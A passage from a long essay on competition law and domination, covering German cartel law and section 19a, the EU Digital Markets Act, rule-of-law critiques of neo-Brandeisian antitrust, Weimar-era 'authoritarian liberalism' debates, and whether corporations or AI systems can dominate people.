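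Böhm's fear of ministerial discretion also proved reasonable. Since 1973 the economics minister has been able to approve a merger the Cartel Office has blocked if it serves an overriding public interest. In 2016 Sigmar Gabriel used this power to let Edeka, Germany's largest grocer, buy the Kaiser's Tengelmann supermarkets, with conditions to protect jobs. A court suspended his decision, partly because his talks with the companies raised doubts about his impartiality.

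### Acting before the abuse

Proving that a firm dominates a market and has abused its position can take years. The Cartel Office opened a case about Facebook's data collection in 2016 and closed it only in 2024. Cole and Hartmann connect such delays with the next major change to the law, section 19a of the GWB. Since January 2021, this section has let the office act against large digital firms without first proving that they dominate the market in question.

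The office first decides whether a firm is of "paramount significance for competition across markets", considering its money, data, position in related markets and how much other businesses depend on it. This finding lasts five years but does not itself forbid anything. The office can then prohibit particular conduct, such as favouring the firm's own products or obstructing rivals, unless the firm shows a good reason for it. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which saves years.

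The office has made this finding about Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Amazon and Apple appealed, and the court upheld the findings in April 2024 and March 2025 respectively. In Amazon's case, it ruled that the office did not have to prove a concrete danger to competition, only that Amazon had the means to harm it. German law can therefore respond to a capacity that a firm has not used, which is close to the republican concern. But the office must make a second decision to restrict the firm.

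In February 2026 the office made such a decision about Amazon's control over sellers' prices. Amazon's software checks what independent sellers charge on its German marketplace, and if it flags a price as too high, Amazon may hide or remove the offer. The office banned this except in extreme cases and ordered Amazon to pay about 59 million euros. Amazon said the decision would harm shoppers and announced an appeal.

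A simple price test would favour Amazon, since its controls push prices down. The office objected that Amazon competes with these sellers, and that the sellers cannot tell what price will make them lose their place on the page. This case is much closer to the lamp maker's complaint than any of the American cases against the platforms. But the ruling covers only one way of using power over sellers, and does not require Amazon to keep a seller it would rather remove.

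The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which large platforms have had to obey since March 2024, imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers" instead of prohibiting conduct case by case. The duties apply whether or not a firm has been shown to harm competition. The European Commission identifies gatekeepers mainly by size. A firm normally qualifies if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and either is worth at least 75 billion euros or has annual EU sales of at least 7.5 billion euros.

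The Act aims to make markets contestable and fair. Contestability means that other firms can overcome barriers to entry and challenge the gatekeeper with better products. Fairness means that the gatekeeper does not use its position to take disproportionate advantage of the businesses that depend on it. If the lamp maker's marketplace were a gatekeeper, the Act would forbid it to stop her from selling more cheaply on her own website, to use her private sales data to compete with her, or to rank its own lamps above hers without good reason. An earlier EU regulation, which took effect in 2020, entitled her to an explanation if the marketplace removed her. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million for breaking the Act.

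Contestability resembles Eucken's principle of open markets, and several of the duties target what Böhm called obstruction. But many of these duties came from the Commission's antitrust cases. As with the treaty, the resemblance alone does not show where the rules came from.

### How much of the theory survived

| What the Freiburg School wanted | Act of 1957 | German law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on cartels | Yes, with many licences and exempt industries | Yes, with far fewer exceptions |
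| The breakup of avoidable monopolies | No | Merger control, and breakup as a last resort |
| Unavoidable monopolists that behave as if they had competitors | No as-if test | An as-if test for prices and terms |
| No privileges from politicians | The minister can license cartels | The minister can approve blocked mergers |

Since November 2023, the Cartel Office has been able to order a dominant firm to sell parts of its business even if the firm has broken no law. It may do so only as a last resort, after an investigation finds a serious and lasting disturbance of competition. This power is closer to the Josten Draft than anything in the Act of 1957 was.

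The cartel ban came from American pressure as well as ordoliberal ideas. Kronstein notes that the Allied cartel laws stayed in force until the German parliament agreed on a replacement. Industry therefore had a reason to accept a compromise, since without one it would have remained under American rules. Heil and Vorbrugg thought the Act clearly followed the American model, while Murach-Brand (2004), in *Antitrust auf deutsch*, describes a conflict between American antitrust and the European cartel tradition. Cole and Hartmann found that the committee studied foreign experience without copying foreign law. A ministry official told it, for example, that in 11 years the American Supreme Court had broken up only one monopoly, with little success. American pressure probably best explains why West Germany got a competition law so soon, but Böhm and Erhard had more influence on its content.

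Kronstein also credited Erhard and the Freiburg School with the country's economic recovery. The Act cannot explain the recovery, because the boom was well under way before 1958, when officials were still licensing cartels. France also grew quickly, although its main response to private monopoly was to nationalise basic industries. Erhard's decision to free most prices in 1948 may have mattered much more to growth, but that was a different part of the programme.

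Germany still bans cartels, and Parliament has strengthened the ban by removing most of the exceptions. Eucken's hope for an economy in which no firm has power over others was abandoned, and Böhm had stopped calling for the law to achieve it before the first German statute passed.

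## Can antitrust aimed at power respect the rule of law?

Franz Böhm worried about ministers who intervened in individual cartel cases. Many American antitrust lawyers have a broader worry about the neo-Brandeisians. They think a law against private power, unlike one against harm to consumers, would let officials do more or less what they liked.

The worry rests on the idea of the rule of law that Hayek set out in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) and developed in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Hayek argued that laws should be general, so that nobody can aim them at a particular person. People should be able to know them in advance, and officials should apply them without favour. People under such laws can plan around them and do not need an official's goodwill.

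"Too much power" is hard to turn into a law of this kind because nobody agrees how to measure it. It could mean a large market share, thousands of dependent suppliers, or an owner rich enough to intimidate senators. Officials who may act on any of these grounds can find a case against almost every big company, so each company's safety depends on whether they choose to look. The law would replace a private master with a far more powerful public one, because the marketplace that could remove the lamp maker at will would now have to stay on good terms with a regulator that could break it up just as freely.

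In 1960 Hayek wrote that he was "seriously alarmed" by the arbitrary character of policies to limit the size of firms. He also thought it absurd that some large American companies were afraid to cut prices in case the government sued them.

Robert Bork also argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* that elected legislators should decide how to weigh the interests of shoppers against those of small shopkeepers, and that firms deserved fair warning. A judge who has to protect both groups must decide how much extra shoppers should pay for bread to keep one more baker in business. The statute gives him no rule for making that trade-off, so he has to invent one, and firms learn what it is only when they lose in court.

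Wright, Dorsey and colleagues (2019), in *Requiem for a Paradox*, apply these arguments to the neo-Brandeisians, whose programme they call "hipster antitrust". They add that a vague "public interest" or "citizen interest" test would lead companies to lobby officials harder, a danger Dorsey, Rybnicek and Wright (2018) had already discussed in *Hipster Antitrust Meets Public Choice Economics*.

Their main example is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which reviews media and telephone mergers under a public interest test. In 2008 it let the only two American satellite radio companies, Sirius and XM, merge in return for a three-year freeze on the basic subscription price. The next year the merged company raised its charges for extra subscriptions and started charging for online listening. But the Justice Department had already cleared the same merger under ordinary antitrust law, which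 weakens the example.

### Shoes and groceries

Critics of the older antitrust law often cite two merger cases. In *Brown Shoe Co., Inc. v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled against a merger between Brown and Kinney, which it ranked third and eighth among the country's shoe sellers. Brown made only about 4 per cent of the country's shoes, and Kinney's shops sold a little over 1 per cent. But in Dodge City, Kansas, the two companies together sold 57 per cent of women's shoes.

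Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress had wanted to protect "competition, not competitors". Later in the same opinion, he wrote that it had also wanted to protect small, locally owned businesses, even if that sometimes meant higher prices. A lawyer could therefore cite the opinion for either side of many cases.

Four years later the Supreme Court condemned the merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains, Von's and Shopping Bag. Von's had 4.7 per cent of local sales in 1958 and Shopping Bag had 4.2 per cent. Justice Hugo Black relied largely on the falling number of people who owned a single grocery store, from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961. (Richard Posner, later a leading Chicago critic of such decisions, argued the government's case.)

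Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, pointed out that the market leader's share had fallen from 14 to 8 per cent in ten years, that 173 new chains had appeared in about the same time, and that more than half of the merging companies' stores were too far apart to compete. The only consistency he could find in the Court's merger decisions was that "the Government always wins". If so, officials decided whether a merger could proceed when they chose whether to sue.

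But Stewart also accused the Court of creating a "startling per se rule" by counting heads, which is nearly the opposite complaint. A ban on mergers between successful grocers wherever small shops were disappearing might be bad for shoppers, but grocers could understand it. Justice Byron White's concurring opinion came closer to a usable rule. Where the eight largest firms had more than 40 per cent of a market, he would have treated any merger involving one of the leaders as suspect. Wright and colleagues present the decision as proof of incoherence, but much of what was wrong with it was poor economics.

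### One merger under two methods

American officials measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Suppose one firm has 30 per cent of a market and fourteen others have 5 per cent each. The index is 30² + 14 × 5², or 1,250. If the largest firm buys one of the others, the index rises by 35² − 30² − 5², or 300, to 1,550.

Officials have published guidelines on which mergers they will challenge since 1968, and the thresholds have changed a great deal.

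| Guidelines | Threshold | Result for this merger |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | In a market like this one, the buyer has at least 25% and the target at least 1% | Officials would normally sue |
| 2010 | Index above 2,500 and up by more than 200 | No presumption, though officials might investigate |
| 2023 | Index above 1,800, or merged share above 30%, with the index up by more than 100 in either case | Presumed illegal |

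The merged firm would have 35 per cent of the market, so the merger would meet the 2023 share test even though the index would stay below 1,800. The companies could still defend it by showing, for example, that new rivals would soon enter or that cost savings would benefit customers. The Los Angeles grocery merger would have raised the index by only about 39, far too little to meet either test.

A full consumer welfare inquiry needs much more evidence than market shares. Wright and colleagues list profit margins, possible new rivals, cost savings, internal documents and testimony. Economists may also simulate the merger or estimate upward pricing pressure, which is how much the merger increases a firm's incentive to raise its price.

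Suppose both firms sell a product for 100 dollars that costs 60 dollars to make. If the small firm raises its price, it loses 40 dollars of profit on every customer who leaves. After the merger, its owners would keep the profit on those who moved to the large firm. If customers switch in proportion to the other firms' market shares, nearly 32 in every 100 would move to the large firm, and the owners would recover about 12.60 dollars for each customer the small firm lost. This affects the small firm's price much as a cost increase of 12.60 dollars would. But if a survey shows that only 5 in 100 would move to the large firm, the owners would recover only 2 dollars, and a cost saving of 3 dollars a unit would more than cancel the effect, so the outcome of the case could depend on this one estimate.

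Estimates of this kind are hard to predict. When AT&T tried to buy Time Warner, the government's expert, Carl Shapiro, forecast that television subscribers would pay about 45 cents more a month. AT&T's expert found that earlier mergers of the same type had not raised prices. In 2018 the judge rejected Shapiro's model and allowed the deal. Both economists applied the consumer welfare standard, and nobody planning the merger could have known which one the judge would believe.

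Wright and colleagues admit that telling harmful conduct from useful conduct can be "notoriously difficult". They quote the economist Daniel O'Brien's warning that people with political aims can pick whichever economic model supports them. They also accept some fixed rules, such as the ban on price-fixing, because it is clear and rarely wrong. They concede that thresholds based on market shares would be clearer than a public interest test, but object that such thresholds are inaccurate. That objection concerns how many harmless mergers the law should block and has little to do with the rule of law.

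Predictability can also favour one side. The legal scholar Michael Carrier studied 222 antitrust cases that American courts decided between 1999 and 2009 by weighing the effects in each case. In 97 per cent of them, the plaintiff lost at the first stage for failing to show harm to competition. Companies could predict that result quite well, much as the government could predict its victories in Stewart's day.

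Thresholds leave officials some discretion too. The agencies changed them in 2010 and 2023 without a vote in Congress, although their guidelines do not bind the courts. Someone also has to define the market. If a judge added enough nearby products to make the market 50 per cent larger, the shares in the example would fall to 20 and 3.3 per cent, and the merged firm's share would be well below the 30 per cent test.

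Market share is also only a rough guide to power over other people. A threshold closer to the neo-Brandeisians' concern would count the businesses that depend on a firm, as the European Union's rules for gatekeepers partly do. The rule-of-law objection is much stronger against the FTC's 2022 policy, which relied on words like "exploitative" and set no threshold.

### Officials whom people can challenge

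Republicans can answer that they oppose domination by the state as well as by private powers. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that public power avoids domination only if people can contest what officials do. Officials must give reasons, and someone independent must be able to hear complaints and overrule the officials. American merger law partly meets this requirement, because the agencies generally have to persuade a court before they can block a merger that the companies want to defend.

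The protection has gaps. Merger agreements expire, so a company facing a year in court may abandon the deal or accept conditions that no judge would have imposed. An official who wants a favour may therefore only need to threaten a lawsuit. A lawsuit is also much easier to contest than a decision not to bring one. A supplier who fears a merger usually cannot force the government to oppose it.

### From Nixon to *Trump v. Slaughter*

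In 1969 the Justice Department sued to make the conglomerate ITT give up several companies it had bought, although ITT mostly did not compete with them. In April 1971 President Nixon called the deputy attorney general and ordered him to drop an appeal in one of the cases. The department settled that summer, and ITT kept its most valuable purchase, the Hartford insurance company. An ITT subsidiary had meanwhile pledged money for the Republican convention, but investigators never proved that the pledge had bought the settlement. Under a consumer welfare standard the department would probably not have sued, so Nixon could not have helped ITT by intervening.

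Nixon's other idea, which did not need a broad law, was that the threat of an antitrust suit could make the television networks treat him better. White House tapes from 1971 record him discussing this with an aide. The government sued the networks the next year, on the ordinary ground that they monopolised programming.

After the ITT affair, Congress passed the Tunney Act of 1974, which requires a judge to check that a Justice Department antitrust settlement is in the public interest. In January 2025 the department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, alleging that the merged company and Cisco would have more than 70 per cent of the American market for office wireless networks. It settled in June, shortly before trial, and then fired two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, said that lobbyists with friends in the administration had corrupted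 the process, which the department denied. The judge reviewing the settlement under the Tunney Act let a group of states join the proceedings. Whichever account is right, a vague legal goal cannot explain what happened, because the original complaint was about prices and innovation.

The warning about public interest tests was right in the case of the FCC, whose test gave officials more discretion. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, about three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. Paramount said the payment had nothing to do with the merger. But Skydance also promised to appoint someone to hear complaints of bias at CBS, a concession that has no place in an ordinary antitrust case.

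The FTC relied on more familiar law that year when it demanded documents from Media Matters, a left-wing media monitoring group, for an investigation of advertising boycotts. In August a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

A clear standard and an independent judge can thus stop officials from attacking enemies without good grounds, but they do much less to stop officials from sparing friends. On this evidence, control over enforcement did more to make abuse possible than the law's goal did, though a vague goal let officials demand more.

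Congress tried to limit presidents' control of the FTC by giving its five commissioners seven-year terms and letting the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that this left only two commissioners, both Republicans. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the limit on removal was unconstitutional, and overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

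Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that commissioners use the president's power, so they must answer to him, as he answers to the people. He thought that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. Slaughter had argued in an interview, quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), that independence lets commissioners decide cases on the merits. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had given the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown" (Common Dreams, *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026). The majority left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court held the same day that the administration should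 have let a Federal Reserve official argue her case when it fired her.

Roberts's argument is partly republican, since nobody should hold public power without answering for it. But voters judge a president only every four years and on everything he does, so elections do little to help a company or supplier harmed by one antitrust decision. A commissioner whom the president can fire at will also has reason to anticipate the president's wishes, just as the lamp maker has reason to anticipate those of the company running the marketplace.

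Independence would not have prevented all these abuses. The Justice Department made the ITT and Juniper settlements, and its antitrust officials never had the protection from removal that FTC commissioners had. Even if Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed at the FTC, a Republican majority could have outvoted them, although they could still have published dissents for judges and reporters to use.

The president does not control all antitrust enforcement, because American states can sue on their own, and people injured by a violation can sue for three times their losses. Hayek preferred to rely on private suits, so that no official would choose the targets. In the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), he proposed that courts should refuse to enforce any agreement in restraint of trade, and that people should be able to claim multiple damages from a firm that had tried to coerce them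 by treating them worse than others. Under his proposal, the lamp maker could sue if the marketplace removed her to stop her from selling elsewhere, but probably not if it removed her on a whim.

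## Does limiting private power need a state that is too strong?

Under Hayek's proposal, people harmed by firms would have done much of the work of restraining them, through private lawsuits. The Freiburg School relied more on the state, which had to be strong enough to refuse favours to any cartel, landowner or union. Critics argue that this demand for a strong state made ordoliberalism authoritarian from the start. They rely heavily on what its founders wrote in 1932, when the Weimar Republic was close to collapse.

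### A state above the interest groups

By 1932 German chancellors had been governing by presidential decree for two years, without a majority in parliament, and more than five million people were unemployed. That year Walter Eucken published an essay arguing that the state had grown weaker while doing more. Whenever it helped one group, it hurt others, who then demanded help too. For example, a tariff on grain raises the price of bread, so workers ask for higher wages and their employers ask for tariffs too. Eucken blamed mass democracy as well as the lobbies. Bonefeld (2016) quotes him in *Authoritarian Liberalism* on the "chaotic force of the masses".

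That September the economist Alexander Rüstow, who worked for the machine builders' association, spoke on the same theme to a meeting of social scientists in Dresden. He thought the growth of government, which many people took for a sign of strength, showed pitiful weakness, because greedy groups were tearing the state apart and each carrying off a piece. He proposed a "liberal interventionism" that would speed up changes in the market instead of resisting them. If foreign competition had ruined a farming district, the state should stop propping it up with tariffs, retrain the farmers who could adapt, and give the others land where they could make a living.

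No lobby would ask for such a policy, so it needed a different kind of state. Rüstow called for "a state above the economy, above the interest groups where it belongs" (translated in Hartwich, 2009, *Neoliberalism*). This state would lead by authority rather than force and would gain strength by doing less. He said it could rest on the decent core in even the most selfish citizen, which wants decent government. He also saw hopeful signs in recent German politics, although the government had been bypassing parliament.

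In November the lawyer Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party the following year, addressed 1,500 representatives of heavy industry. He distinguished two kinds of "total" state. The first is weak because it yields to interest groups and so interferes everywhere. The second keeps out of most economic life but controls the army, radio and cinema. Schmitt's diagnosis was close to Rüstow's, and Rüstow had borrowed some of Schmitt's terms. But Schmitt's example of courageous state power was Chancellor Franz von Papen's removal of Prussia's Social Democrat-led government in July 1932.

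### Heller's phrase and its later users

The Social Democrat Hermann Heller, who had argued against Schmitt in court over Prussia, answered him early in 1933. His *Authoritarian Liberalism?* described a state that would withdraw from the economy and social policy but control political and intellectual life. Heller expected this state to keep subsidising big banks, industry and landowners. Papen's finance minister had said that nearly nine in ten Germans lived on incomes averaging less than 1,500 marks a year for a family of four. Heller concluded that this programme needed a dictatorship because voters would not put up with it for long.

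Later writers extended his phrase to the ordoliberals. Streeck (2015), in *Heller, Schmitt and the Euro*, links Schmitt to them through Rüstow, and describes the authoritarian liberal state as weak towards the capitalist economy but strong against democratic interference. Bonefeld accepts the second point but argues, as he had in *Freedom and the Strong State* (2012), that a state which has to create and police markets cannot be weak towards the economy.

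In *Authoritarian Liberalism, authoritarian managerialism and the search for alternatives*, Joerges (2022) notes that Heller never mentioned the ordoliberals. He says it is a mistake to read Heller's essay as an attack on them, and admits he once read it that way himself. The ordoliberals' programmes did differ from Papen's. Rüstow attacked subsidies of the kind Heller expected Papen to keep, and he exempted unemployment relief from his criticism, while Papen's apologist called unemployment insurance nonsense. Schmitt did not ask his audience of industrialists to accept a law against cartels. But Heller's main charge was contempt for parliamentary government, and on that point the ordoliberals' resemblance to Papen's camp is harder to dismiss.

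In the debate since then, people have mixed up what these men believed in 1932, what their theory implies, and what institutions built in its name have done. The evidence on each supports a different conclusion.

### What the founders believed and did

Rüstow suggested in 1929 that a chancellor should be able to govern without a majority for a limited time, after which parliament would judge the results. Bonefeld says that the founders, including Eucken, favoured a temporary dictatorship under Papen. But he also writes that it would be wrong to read their position as an argument for dictatorship, because they wanted to preserve economic liberty. That is a fair description of their aim, but a government given emergency powers may not give them up.

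The case against Eucken is weaker. *Was Walter Eucken a proponent of authoritarian liberalism?* concludes that he was not, whether the term means Schmitt's programme or economic freedom without democratic decisions, although he and Schmitt described the state's entanglement with the economy in similar ways. Dathe (2009), in *Walter Euckens Weg zum Liberalismus (1918-1934)*, uses family papers to trace Eucken's move from a conservative background to liberal views, so his 1932 essay may date from the middle of that change. Franz Böhm's debt to Schmitt is clearer. In 1933 he adopted Schmitt's idea that a constitution is a comprehensive decision and applied it to freedom of trade. Joerges quotes a scholar who thinks Böhm turned the concept against Schmitt by using it to defend a liberal economy.

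The founders' account of the crisis was also questionable. Wilkinson (2021), in *Authoritarian Liberalism in Late Weimar*, argues that the suppression of democracy, not an excess of it, prepared the way for Hitler. The Nazis won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928, 18 per cent in 1930, after the first months of government by decree, and 37 per cent in July 1932, after two years of decrees and harsh spending cuts. The order of events supports Wilkinson, though the Depression would have helped extremists under any government. But the parliamentary paralysis that Eucken and Rüstow described was real. The last government with a majority had fallen in March 1930, before rule by decree began, because its parties could not agree on unemployment insurance.

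What these men did after January 1933 counts in their favour. Rüstow and Wilhelm Röpke went into exile. Eucken opposed the philosopher Martin Heidegger when Heidegger, a Nazi, ran Freiburg University. The authorities suspended Böhm from teaching in 1938 because at a dinner party he had criticised the persecution of the Jews. According to Joerges, Eucken and Böhm belonged to the Confessing Church, which resisted Nazi control of Protestantism, and to a Freiburg opposition group that formed right after the pogrom of November 1938. After the attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944, the Gestapo interrogated Eucken and arrested his colleagues Constantin von Dietze and Adolf Lampe.

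Alfred Müller-Armack, who later coined the term "social market economy", joined the Nazi party in 1933 and wrote a book welcoming the new state. He did not belong to the Freiburg group, which rejected some of his ideas on social policy after the war.

As Joerges also says, the Freiburg group's opposition to Hitler did not make its members democrats. A 1943 memorandum on Germany's future had an appendix, written mainly by Dietze, that condemned the murder of the Jews but proposed that Jews everywhere should have the legal status of foreigners. After 1945 the school worked within parliamentary democracy. Böhm led the West German delegation that negotiated compensation with Israel, then sat in parliament until 1965.

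### Germany and the euro

West Germany never adopted the constitution the ordoliberals wanted. In 1954 its Constitutional Court upheld a law that made firms pay towards investment in coal, steel and energy, and ruled that the constitution did not commit the country to any one economic system. It took the same view in 1979, when employers challenged the codetermination law for large companies. The cartel law is an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can change and has changed many times.

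Joerges thinks these defeats encouraged ordoliberals to look to Europe. The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in *Globalists* (2018) that Hayek and his allies, among them Böhm's pupil Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, wanted international law to shield markets from national democracies. Wilkinson extends this history to the euro. A treaty gives the European Central Bank its independence and limits governments' deficits, and amending it normally requires the consent of every member state.

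The Greek crisis is the critics' best example. On 5 July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms. A week later, the other eurozone governments got Greece to accept terms that were at least as harsh, including new rules on Sunday trading, pharmacy ownership, milk and bakeries. Some of the old rules may have protected local producers at shoppers' expense, as Böhm would have complained. But Greek voters had little say in whether to keep them. The legal scholar Somek calls this style of government authoritarian even without open repression. *Hermann Heller and the European Crisis* (2015) cautiously supports this use of Heller but finds that recent writers play down parts of his argument.

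It is less clear that ordoliberals were responsible. Joerges reports that the Bundesbank and hundreds of German economists criticised the plan for a common currency, and that the treaty combined German principles with French ways of making decisions. He also quotes the political scientist Philip Manow, who thinks French and Italian leaders hoped European rules would hold down wages at home. Lars Feld, who heads the Walter Eucken Institute, says that ordoliberal principles inspired important parts of the monetary union but governments never put them into practice. In the crisis, leaders improvised in private, which is nearly the opposite of government by fixed rules. But Feld's defence is too easy, because ordoliberals, whose theory depends on binding rules, have to explain who will make governments keep them.

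Most of this dispute concerns money and budgets. A country could have strict laws against cartels and dominant firms without joining a currency union or limiting its deficit.

### Should a majority be able to repeal competition law?

Ordoliberals argue from their account of capture that competition rules should be out of a majority's reach. In the earlier example of ten equal trades, a cartel brought each household in its trade 500 marks a year and cost every household 80. Suppose each trade has one vote in parliament, and parliament decides which trades may have cartels.

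| Trades with cartels | Each household in those trades | Each other household |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | gains 180 marks | loses 320 marks |
| 6 | gains 20 marks | loses 480 marks |
| 7 | loses 60 marks | loses 560 marks |

Six of the ten trades can vote themselves cartels and gain 20 marks per household, but this costs the other four trades 480 marks per household. If the constitution requires a two-thirds majority, the six need a seventh trade, and if that trade also gets a cartel, none of the seven gains. The two-thirds rule protects the minority and removes the reason to lobby.

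But suppose four trades had enough friends among the constitution's drafters to get their cartels written into it. The other six now want to abolish those cartels and would win an ordinary vote, but they are one vote short of two thirds. The two-thirds requirement that kept lobbies out now protects the ones that got in first. It would also stop a majority that had changed its mind for good reasons. Whether it is fair to put a rule beyond the reach of ordinary majorities therefore depends on the rule and how it was made.

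Böhm gave a partial answer in 1947, when he wrote that the free market is "the most perfect expression of mass democracy", because buyers vote on prices every minute. But richer buyers have more votes, and people can't decide through their purchases whether couriers should be allowed to bargain together.

Joerges and Everson, in *The Legal Proprium of the Economic Constitution*, explain that ordoliberals want courts and independent agencies to administer competition law. Mestmäcker thought the European rules drew their legitimacy from freedoms that people can enforce in court, not from the continuing approval of national parliaments. His critic Rudolf Wiethölter, who succeeded Böhm at Frankfurt, asked what role politics had in this account. Wiethölter thought that Germany's cartel law carried out a political programme, and the eight-year dispute over the law supports his view.

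A case about Dutch musicians shows what the difference can mean in practice. In 2014 the European Court of Justice held that a union's agreement on minimum fees for substitute orchestra players was exempt from competition law only if the players were self-employed in name alone. The musicians could put their side to a court, but the Dutch parliament could not have overturned the ruling if it disagreed, because the treaty ranks above national law. In its 2022 guidelines, the Commission rather than the voters decided to take a more generous view of people who work alone.

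### Limiting the state that limits the firm

Republicans also distrust simple majorities. Pettit wants important laws to be hard to change, and he has defended leaving interest rates and electoral boundaries to independent bodies because politicians have too much to gain from controlling them. He differs from the ordoliberals mainly in what he asks of such bodies. In his account, citizens are the law's authors because they elect the lawmakers, and its editors because they can contest official decisions.

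Germany's Federal Cartel Office comes fairly close to this. It must give reasons, courts can overrule it, and parliament can rewrite its statute. The European rules give people much the same rights in court but make it far harder for voters to change the rule, so a musician who objects to the treaty itself may be able to argue only that officials misread it.

Some republicans think Pettit trusts judges and commissions too much. Richard Bellamy argues in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) that citizens are free of domination when they have equal votes and lawmakers must keep winning their support, and that a court that can strike down their laws also dominates them. His view fits the four protected trades well, but it leaves the minority unprotected when six trades combine.

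A right to challenge decisions does not help everyone equally. Facebook could fight the Cartel Office for years, while the lamp maker could hardly afford to challenge one decision.

The ordoliberals never explained how a captured state could become strong. The political theorist Thomas Biebricher makes this criticism in *The Political Theory of Neoliberalism* (2019). A parliament controlled by lobbies will not vote to free itself, so reformers are tempted to look for a ruler who can act without it. Rüstow gave a democratic answer by trusting in the decent core of each citizen, but he gave no reason to expect that citizens' decency would overcome the lobbies' influence.

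Heller's followers have the opposite difficulty, because the strong state he wanted would direct the economy in the spirit of socialism and so have more favours to hand out than the one Rüstow complained about. Heller blamed Weimar's democrats for not understanding power, but he does not explain in his essay how voters would keep organised groups from taking those favours. Pettit offers safeguards against both dangers but no measure of how hard a law should be to change. In the example, lobbies can buy the law if changing it takes six votes, while a bad law can stay in place permanently if changing it takes seven.

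## Can corporations and AI systems dominate people?

Pettit wants safeguards against companies as well as officials, but by his definition only an agent, not a mere system, can dominate anyone. It is therefore unclear whether the company that runs the lamp maker's marketplace dominates her or only its managers do. It is even less clear who or what, if anything, dominates her when software makes the decisions.

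### A decision that nobody supports

Pettit and Christian List argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right, with aims and judgments that do not reduce to those of their members. Suppose the marketplace's policy is to remove a seller only if she has broken the delivery rules, customers have suffered, and she has had fair warning. Three managers vote separately on whether each condition is met.

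| | Broke the rules? | Customers suffered? | Fair warning? | Remove her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the policy |

Every manager thinks the lamp maker should stay, but the company removes her. If the managers voted directly on removal, she would stay, but that decision would contradict the company's own findings. List and Pettit proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a group cannot always keep its judgments consistent if it settles each question only by its members' views on that question.

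List also argues from social science in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them. If nobody can explain a firm's behaviour without doing this, List thinks there is provisional reason to believe that the firm really has goals and beliefs, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. The argument does not apply to a crowd of pedestrians, or even to workers on strike, because the individuals remain the agents.

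Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that members vote strategically to gain control of their group. Ann wants the lamp maker to stay, so she could say that it broke no rules. Because Carla already thinks so, Ann's vote would change the majority on the first question. An outsider who took the company's findings at face value would think it doubted the evidence about deliveries, when in fact Ann had voted to keep the lamp maker. Moen concludes that social explanations should do without group agents.

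His objection is strongest when someone controls the company. It is weaker when the company keeps the same aims after all its managers have changed, or when nobody inside it has much control. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would have held the company itself responsible.

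The lamp maker has a master on either view, but the remedies differ. If Ann controls the company, replacing or supervising her might free the lamp maker. If the company is the agent, the next manager will take over the same power, so the law has to restrain the company.

### Software with or without a will

List thinks a corporation can be viewed as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. For him, an agent needs a representation of how things are, a goal, and the ability to act on both. Companies and some computer systems can meet these conditions. An important difference, in his view, is that a company acts only through its members, while an AI system may operate with hardly any human involvement. He compares an AI system's designers to the parents of an adult child, who helped shape the child but do not usually answer for what it does.

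Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, think software could reduce domination because it has no will. They focus mainly on government. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has considerable discretion, so people have reason to be deferential towards him. An automated system that applied a fixed rule would have no intentions of its own, treat like cases alike, and not reward flattery.

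Sparks and Jayaram attach conditions to this claim. The people's representatives must adopt the system or delegate the task, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it should consider only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. Bank loan software that customers cannot challenge and that serves only the bank's interests meets none of these conditions, and it carries out the bankers' will. They also admit that something may be lost even under a good system, since people can criticise software but cannot sensibly resent it.

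*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's definition to social media and advertising algorithms and the companies that own them. One of Hamilton's examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that ads for rings will appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. The example is weak, because Pettit counts only more or less intentional interference, and nobody at the advertising company intends to ruin a proposal. Hamilton's better example is Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI blocked his access to try to stop the campaign, but Miller stayed on the ballot and lost the primary. The block may have been sensible, but a private company made the decision and the voters had no control over it.

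Hamilton sometimes says that the algorithms themselves dominate people, but most of his evidence concerns executives. He considers his argument compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's, because they too think a system can transmit its owners' power. He disagrees more with Jamie Susskind, who proposes in *The Digital Republic* (2022) that algorithms should meet moral standards a community has chosen democratically. Hamilton replies that a majority's standards can also leave some people dominated.

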